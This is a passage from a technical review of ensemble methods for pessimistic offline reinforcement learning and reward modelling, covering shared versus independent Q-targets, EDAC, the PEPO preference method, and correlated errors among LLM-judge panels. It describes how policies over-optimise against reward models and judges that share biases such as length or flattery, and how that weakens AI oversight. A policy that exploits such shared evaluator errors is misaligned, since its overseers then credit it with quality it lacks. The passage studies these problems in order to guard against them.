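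The comparison is limited because Q-networks train partly on their own predictions. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would choose next. If the network overrates a′, the error spreads to its estimate for s, and then to its estimates for the states that lead to s. A reward model doesn't spread errors this way because it learns from human choices. Offline benchmarks also record true rewards from a simulator, and the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes for simplicity that the learner knows the reward function. Ensembles of Q-networks therefore have to handle missing data but not biased labels.

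### Shared and independent targets

With independent targets, each Q-network trains on its own estimate of the next state's value, and the pessimistic rule combines the networks' estimates only when the policy chooses actions. With shared targets, the rule also combines the estimates during training, so every network trains on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that most earlier methods shared targets and showed that sharing them can turn the pessimism penalty into a bonus.

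The reversal happens because lowering a target in one place can raise a network's estimate somewhere else. In the same way, lowering the leftmost data point tilts a fitted straight line and raises its right end.

Suppose the networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for action A and 3 for action B, with γ = 0.9. Suppose also that lowering the target that depends on B by one point raises every network's estimate for A by 0.6. Shared targets subtract 3 from B's value, which lowers that target by 2.7 and raises the estimate for A by 1.62. A's own penalty is 1, so A gets a net bonus of 0.62. With independent targets, each network's error on A becomes its original error on A minus 0.54 times its error on B. If these two errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1² + 1.62²), so A gets a penalty of 1.9.

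Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the general result for infinitely wide networks. Let C be a matrix that records how strongly the estimate at each next state responds to each training target, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … add up the effects of repeated backups. If dⱼ is the vector of network j's initial deviations, then

independent penalty = standard deviation of B·dⱼ

shared penalty = B·(standard deviation of dⱼ).

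A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the independent penalty never becomes a bonus. The shared penalty can, because B may contain negative entries.

To check that this can happen with finite data, they simulated linear models on random datasets of 25 transitions, with γ = 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the backups might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state and action. They do not report how many runs they discarded, so we know only that the rate among valid runs is at least 22%. But a bonus on one of 25 pairs does not make the estimates optimistic overall.

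The networks are independent only in a narrow sense, because they all train on the same transitions and differ only in their initial weights. As in any seed ensemble, noise in the data therefore doesn't make them disagree.

### Results on mazes

Their method, MSG, trains the networks with independent targets and rewards the policy with the mean minus four or eight standard deviations, a much heavier penalty than the single standard deviation Eisenstein and colleagues used. The hardest tests were mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a distant corner. The data contain runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward comes at the goal, so the policy has to join pieces of different runs. CQL and IQL are earlier offline methods, shown with their published scores:

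| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The MSG scores come from the best of eight settings for each task. Shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 networks, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

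On simpler running and hopping tasks, a shared target of the mean minus a standard deviation did worse than a single network. The evidence on a shared minimum is less clear. According to the main text of *Why So Pessimistic?*, with four networks it did as well as MSG, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. In the appendix, it scored no higher than a single network.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three designs that need less computation than separate networks: several heads on one network, one network that processes several copies of the input together, and members that rescale a common set of weights. An ensemble of 64 heads trained at 88% of a single network's speed, compared with 11% for 64 separate networks. The weight-rescaling design did well on the simpler tasks, but all three designs failed on the mazes under most settings. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues found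 that three reward heads on one encoder worked about as well as three separate reward models.

Separate networks were not always enough. When a dataset contained only expert behaviour, MSG also needed a term that lowered the value of the policy's own actions relative to those in the dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues think that an ensemble cannot estimate its uncertainty about bad actions if the data contain none. Reward models trained only on competent responses could have the same weakness.

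### Hundreds of networks, or fewer with different gradients

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, obtained strong results with shared targets, using the minimum of N networks as both the training target and the policy's reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the method averaged 84.5 over 18 datasets, compared with 73.7 for their reproduction of CQL.

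They used 10 networks for a running robot called halfcheetah and 20 for most walker datasets, but 200 to 500 for hopper, a one-legged robot. Hopper needed five or fewer on data saved throughout another agent's training, which contain varied behaviour. The large ensembles were necessary when the data came from a narrower range of behaviour.

An and colleagues traced the problem to the networks' gradients. Suppose all the networks agree about a recorded action, and the policy moves a small distance k away from it in direction w. Network j's estimate changes by about k(w·gⱼ), where gⱼ is its gradient with respect to the action. The variance among networks is therefore

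k² × variance of (w·gⱼ).

If the gradients are similar, all the estimates rise together in some direction. Their spread stays small in that direction, so the minimum rises almost as fast as the mean. For gradients of length 1 whose least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, An and colleagues prove that the variance along some direction is at most k²ε(N − 1)/(Nm), where m is the number of action dimensions. Reward models that all give extra points for length have the same problem, because their scores rise together as answers get longer.

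The remedy, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalises similar gradients at recorded actions. With 50 networks, it changed the hopper scores as follows:

| Source of the hopper data | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium policy | 7.3 | 101.6 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 |
| Medium and expert policies | 46.9 | 110.7 |
| Training history up to medium level | 100.9 | 101.0 |
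| Full training history | 105.6 | 105.4 |

EDAC matched the scores of the 200 to 500 plain networks with an ensemble between a quarter and a tenth of the size. Its average over all 18 datasets was 85.2, less than a point higher than that of the larger ensembles. The term hurt performance on data from a random policy, probably because extra caution about unfamiliar actions kept the new policy close to random behaviour.

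An and colleagues also tried to increase disagreement directly, with a term that rewarded variance in the networks' estimates. On expert walker data, this gave a return of 511 at best, while EDAC reached 5,236. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of their estimates was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. A pessimistic ensemble needs members that disagree more about unfamiliar actions than familiar ones, and raising disagreement everywhere does not provide that.

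These results may also explain part of Ghasemipour and colleagues' finding that a shared minimum did badly with 64 networks. Sixty-four is more than An and colleagues chose for halfcheetah and most walker datasets, but far fewer than hopper needed with plain networks. The maze results cannot be reconciled this way, because An and colleagues did not test mazes.

Later methods have mostly returned to small ensembles. According to *UNIQ* (2026), ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two networks, can match or exceed EDAC. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ReBRAC does worse on two difficult tasks without its ensemble, but proposes an alternative that needs only one network. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) rejects pessimism altogether because it may stop a policy from using what its model has learned about unfamiliar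 situations.

### Splitting the preference data

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* goes further than independent targets by giving each member its own data. Its method, PEPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy to solve for the reward. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be τ·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus an offset for each prompt, so every trained policy implies a reward model.

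PEPO works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons at random into L equal parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one LoRA adapter on each part, with all adapters attached to the same frozen language model.
3. Subtract from each member's implied reward its average over the responses in the other parts, to give the members a common zero.
4. Take the lowest implied reward for each response, and sample from the policy that this cautious reward implies.

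The adapters train with a version of DPO that allows ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1, so underestimating one means overestimating the other. If a tie is possible, both estimates can be low.

Sampling exactly from the final policy is slow, so most of the experiments take the minimum one token at a time. At each step, every token gets the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, and these minima are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one member gives three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The minima are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. The second token, which only one member favoured, ends up well below the 0.4 that member gave it. The third, which both favoured, ends up with more than either gave it, even if it is a poor choice.

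### The guarantee

Let J be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let π* be any policy to compare against. With N comparisons, true rewards between 0 and R, |X| prompts and |A| possible responses, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π_PEPO) ≤ Õ(√(C*·e^R·|X|·|A|²·log(1/δ)/N)),

where Õ hides less important factors. C* measures how well the data cover π*. It is the average over prompts of the sum, over responses, of π*(y|x)²/π_data(y|x), where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If π* always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data, C* is 10.

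PEPO is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, given enough comparisons. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO depends on the policy that the data cover worst. If a response makes up one millionth of the data, the coverage coefficient in DPO's bound is at least a million, because DPO might overrate that response.

The independence of the members matters most in one step of the proof. For a pair of responses A and B, each member estimates the probability that people prefer A as

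(number of times A won)/(number of comparisons + 2),

which is like adding two defeats for A. If every label is an independent draw, the probability that all L members overestimate the true value is at most e^(−2L/7). This is 56% for two members and 32% for four. For the minimum to be safe on every pair at once, the proof requires L to be at least 3.5·log(|X|·|A|²/δ). With only 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses to each and δ = 5%, that means 67 members. The language-model experiments used two to four, so the guarantee does not cover them.

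The proof also treats the problem as a table, in which comparing two responses gives no information about any others. The factor |X|·|A|² means that the data must contain many comparisons for each prompt and pair of responses. A real preference dataset seldom contains the same combination twice, so a language model has to generalise across combinations. Members trained on separate parts of the data could all generalise in the same wrong way.

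Coverage may also be poor. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an RLHF run in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the probability the starting policy gave them. It concludes that coverage coefficients probably become extremely large in practice. PEPO's guarantee would still apply to comparison policies closer to the data, but those may be only slightly better than the starting policy.

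### Experiments with PEPO

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several language models, rated by GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting models on 805 prompts. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell substantially. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, with two ensemble members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more members made the two smaller models worse because each member had less data.

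At their best epochs, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, while the strongest rival, χPO, won 70.7% and 82.8%. Huang and colleagues designed χPO to be pessimistic without an ensemble, by penalising distance from the starting model more heavily than the usual KL penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the starting model wrote the responses in the dataset, which is not true of UltraFeedback. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) identifies this mismatch as a second source of distribution shift that conventional offline reinforcement learning does not face. The PEPO researchers illustrated the problem with a simulation in which the best of three actions made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the starting policy. χPO penalised that action, while PEPO chose it reliably once it had enough data.

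The language-model results do not show that splitting the data caused the improvement, because they include no comparison with L adapters trained on all the data and combined by the same minimum. The researchers left overlapping subsets, which would be closer to bagging, to future work. Each member made only 1/L as many updates per epoch as DPO did, which may partly explain why PEPO over-optimised later than DPO. Every experiment used a single training seed, so the reported errors reflect only variation between prompts.

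The amount of pessimism needed is also unclear. In a test on Llama, the highest win rate came from sampling whole responses according to the members' mean probability minus 0.1 standard deviations. The theory requires √(L − 1) standard deviations, which is 1.4 for three members. Averaging may therefore account for much of the gain, as it did for best-of-n in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

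### Which errors splitting makes independent

Splitting the data makes the errors from random labels independent, because each comparison influences only one member. Bootstrap samples make these errors only partly independent, since any two samples have about 40% of all the comparisons in common. For a simple average, two bootstrap estimates have a correlation of one half over fresh datasets, compared with zero for two estimates from separate parts.

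Splitting the preference data gives a valid measure of sampling error, but it does not make the ensemble's average more accurate, because the mean of L separate estimates has the same variance as one estimate from all the data. Splitting also makes each member noisier, so the minimum becomes more pessimistic. On average, the minimum is 1.5 standard errors below the true value with three members and 2.6 with five, where the standard error is that of the full-data estimate.

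If the labellers share a bias, every part of the split data will contain it. In the earlier example, two responses are equally good but people choose the longer one in 70% of 400 comparisons. Four parts of 100 comparisons each give estimated gaps near 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The lowest of the four averages about 0.62, although the true gap is zero. With 40,000 comparisons, the lowest averages 0.82. In the UltraFeedback experiments, all the members learned from GPT-4's ratings and would reflect its preferences. Where human labellers differ, a developer could assign each person's comparisons to a single part. One person's unusual preference would then affect only one member, but a preference that most labellers share would still affect all of them.

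PEPO's members also share the frozen language model, which determines much of how they generalise. If training provides no information about a response, the members' probabilities for it stay close to the frozen model's, so they can agree without any evidence behind them.

Ensemble members also share an error when the preference model is wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Members trained on separate parts of the data would all come close to this wrong answer, and more data would bring them closer. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement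 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model is trained on the starting policy's responses but then scores a different policy's. Members trained on separate parts of that data would all have this flaw.

### What carries over to reward models

The paradox of shared targets does not apply to ordinary reward models. They are trained without backups, so γ is zero, B is 1, and the two penalties are identical. A similar problem could arise if developers used an ensemble's pessimistic scores to label new training data for its own members.

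The failure of low-compute ensembles on the mazes is weaker evidence about reward models than it looks. In the mazes, value backups can compound a small error in the uncertainty over a long path, whereas a reward model scores each response once.

An and colleagues' argument about gradients carries over more directly, because it does not involve backups. Text has no continuous actions, but a developer could penalise similar gradients with respect to a response's embedding, much as Zhai and colleagues pushed their adapters apart. In the simulated tasks, the recorded rewards were correct, so the networks needed to disagree only where data were missing. Human comparisons may consistently favour both longer answers and correct ones, and a term that forces members to disagree cannot separate the bias from the genuine preference.

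## Panels of separately built evaluators: how correlated their errors are and what disagreement can reveal

Ensemble members trained on separate parts of one dataset still share a pretrained network and any bias in the labels. Evaluators from different companies start from different networks and usually learn from different labels, so their errors might be more independent. Most of the evidence concerns LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use them for the same job as reward models and combine their votes for the same reason.

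### Mistakes that cross model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

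Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong option on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that similar training caused the errors. Averaging still can't remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

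Two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Accurate models from different companies therefore still share many mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on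 harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

### The effective number of members

Dividing the variance of one member's error by the variance of the average error of J members gives the effective number of members:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

This is how many members with independent errors would give an equally steady average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across the 1,000 items, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

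9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

Mixing families helped very little. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

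Later researchers tested larger panels and newer models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used sentence-pair items from the same source as Kohli. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses. Hossain and colleagues' open-weight panel has five models, each with two prompts. Li and colleagues report only the effective number, so the correlation in their row is calculated from that number using the formula.

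| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues, sentence pairs | 32 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

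Judges from different model families share fewer errors than copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 for juries made up of a single model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. The advantage shrinks among frontier models, where judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models.

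A low correlation does not make a panel accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93% of pairs, while that of the ten open-weight judges was right on 60%, counting ties as errors. Adding weaker judges to the frontier models doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's accuracy was 91.5%, still below that of GPT, Claude and Grok. Breiman's forests had the same trade-off between the strength of the trees and the correlation between them.

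Choosing members for both qualities may work better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and another measure of effective size by 25% to 56%. However, they chose the replacements and measured the improvement on the same items, so some of it is probably luck.

Taking the minimum score fails when every member of the panel is wrong together, and the average correlation between pairs can also understate how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 frontier models, yet all 15 were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions. A standard Gaussian model would need a correlation of 0.88 to produce that many joint failures.

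All these correlations describe errors across different questions. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so users of a reward model need to know how errors correlate across those responses.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab analyse that case. As in the worked example, member j's score is the response's true quality q plus a shared error c and a private error uⱼ. The average score contains the same q and c plus the average private error ū, so subtracting it from member j's score leaves

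uⱼ − ū.

Quality and shared error both cancel, so disagreement depends only on private error. If the private errors are independent with equal variance, the average squared distance from the mean score is

(J − 1)/J × variance of uⱼ.

The error of the mean score, by contrast, keeps all the variance of c and only 1/J of the variance of uⱼ.

A panel that disagrees more can have a more accurate average. If a panel of five has no shared error and private errors with a variance of 1, its disagreement is 0.8 and its mean score has an error variance of 0.2. If a second panel, also of five, has a shared error with a variance of 1 and private errors with a variance of 0.1, its disagreement is 0.08, but its mean score has an error variance of 1.02.

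No cleverer calculation on the scores can recover the shared error. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab take any function h that assigns a number to each response. They add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

new quality = q + h

new error of member j = eⱼ − h, where eⱼ = c + uⱼ.

The two changes cancel, so member j's score is still q + eⱼ, and anything calculated from the members' scores is also unchanged. But the average error across members has fallen by h on each response. The same scores are compatible with different amounts of shared error, so we can't tell from them which amount is real. The only restriction on h is that it averages zero over the possible responses, which keeps the average error over those responses at zero.

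In the worked example, five reward models gave the worthless response C scores close to 2. If h were 2 for that response, it would be a good response that all five had scored correctly. Adding more reward models or unlabelled responses would not distinguish these two cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes the equivalent problem for votes, where a common measure of disagreement is zero for any unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong.

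Overcoming this limit requires either an assumption about the form of the shared error or information about quality from outside the panel. A method called CARE uses the first approach and assumes a particular structure for the hidden factors that influence all the judges.

### A bound on overstatement

Even when shared error can't be identified, a limit on its size restricts how far best-of-n can mislead. Afrin and Shihab consider K candidate responses to one prompt, from which a developer picks the one with the highest average score. The overstatement is that score minus the response's true quality. If the members have no constant offset, the expected overstatement is at most

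√(2v log K).

Here v limits the spread of the average error ē. It must satisfy

average of exp(t·ē) ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t.

Gaussian errors with mean zero satisfy this when v is their variance. Heavy-tailed errors do not satisfy it for any v.

The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, since the selected response's error cannot be larger. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t·ē) over the candidates, and that sum averages at most K·exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2 log K/v), which gives the bound. A similar argument shows that the selected response's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this bound on average.

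If each member's error is Gaussian with a variance of 1, the bound for 32 candidates is 2.63 with one member. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls to 2.04 with five members and 1.86 with unlimited members. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises all three figures by 41%.

The candidates need not be independent, but their errors must average to zero over the responses the policy can produce. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors still average to zero given those scores. They say the bound does not cover a policy whose training can violate this condition.

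### Five judges on school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of real reward models on 320 mathematics problems from GSM8K. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five open reward models scored them: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the rules for combining scores, 80 to estimate a guaranteed error limit and 120 for the final test. They ran all 31 possible panels of one to five models so that the choice of models would not distort the comparison between panel sizes.

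Averaging the scores of five judges, instead of using a single judge, raised the true quality of the selected answers by only 0.028 on average (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It reduced the overstatement in the selected answers' scores by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139).

Pessimism had no clear effect on the quality of the selected answers. Selecting by the plain mean gave a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, compared with 13 for the minimum and 13 for the penalised mean. The best single judge, chosen on the fitting problems, gave 9. The minimum and the penalised mean also overstated quality more than the plain mean did.

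The test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from pessimism. The small language model solved only 3% of the problems, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct answer to find. Choosing from 32 answers is much weaker optimisation than choosing from 12,500, as Coste and colleagues did. The audit also covers only one task and one generator.

A separate audit measured the errors of four of the judges against a fifth reward model, based on Llama and outside the ensemble. It estimated that the four judges were worth 1.56 independent ones on answers from one language model and 1.49 on answers from another. These figures imply error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, but errors in the Llama-based model could have inflated these correlations.

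### What an outside check adds

An outside measure of quality makes shared error visible, but only if the measure is itself reliable. Suppose the check reports q + η, where η is its own random error. Measured against it, member j's error becomes eⱼ − η. The same η enters every member's measured error, so it looks exactly like an error that the members share. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, the measured correlation is

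(ρσ² + τ²)/(σ² + τ²).

If the members' errors are independent and the check is as noisy as the members are, the true error correlation is 0 but the measured one is 0.5. Four such members would seem to be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, which is close to what Afrin and Shihab found. Their estimate therefore cannot show how much error the four judges shared. Disagreement among the members is unaffected, because η cancels just as c does.

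Errors in human labels can also make judges' errors look correlated. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked judges from three companies to compare responses on which a user of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, had already voted. All three disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the comparisons, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each comparison had only one vote, which could itself be wrong. If judges made independent mistakes 15% of the time and voters 25% of the time, all three judges would still disagree with the vote on about 15.6% of comparisons. Han and Kim therefore do not treat the result as evidence of shared bias.

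Collecting several fresh labels for each response reduces this noise. Li and colleagues had 100 human labels per item and measured their panel again using fewer. On one task, the panel's estimated effective size fell from 4.24 with all 100 labels to 3.70 with ten and 3.35 with five. But more labels cannot remove a bias that most people share. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for human mistakes, but it requires that human error rates are known and that the mistakes are independent of the judge's.

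A check can also hide errors it shares with the panel. If both overrate long answers, subtracting one score from the other cancels the overrating. The check must therefore come from a different source than the panel. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution meets this requirement and has no random error, but such programs exist only for some tasks.

Where no exact check exists, Afrin and Shihab propose two independent ones. Multiplying the average error measured against the first by the average error measured against the second, and averaging over many responses, gives

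average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = variance of ē,

provided that η₁, η₂ and ē all average zero and are independent. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one check with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

Finding two suitable checks is harder. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from reward models based on Llama and Mistral had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two checks that both tracked quality with independent errors would correlate positively, so at least one failed on the open-ended prompts.

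Guaranteeing a limit on overstatement also takes far more data than the audit had. For the 80 mathematics problems set aside for this purpose, the typical estimated variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. All 855 limits equalled the largest value the scoring scale allowed. The researchers estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

A check aimed at one suspected error can require far fewer resources. Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers and added an expression of doubt to the correct answers, which lowered the accuracy of their five reward models by an average of 22.6%. They then found and removed a direction in each model's final layer that separated hedged from direct answers. This reduced the bias in all five models without significantly lowering their general accuracy. The method worked less well for flattery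 and for preferences for a particular language model's style, which do not correspond to a single direction.
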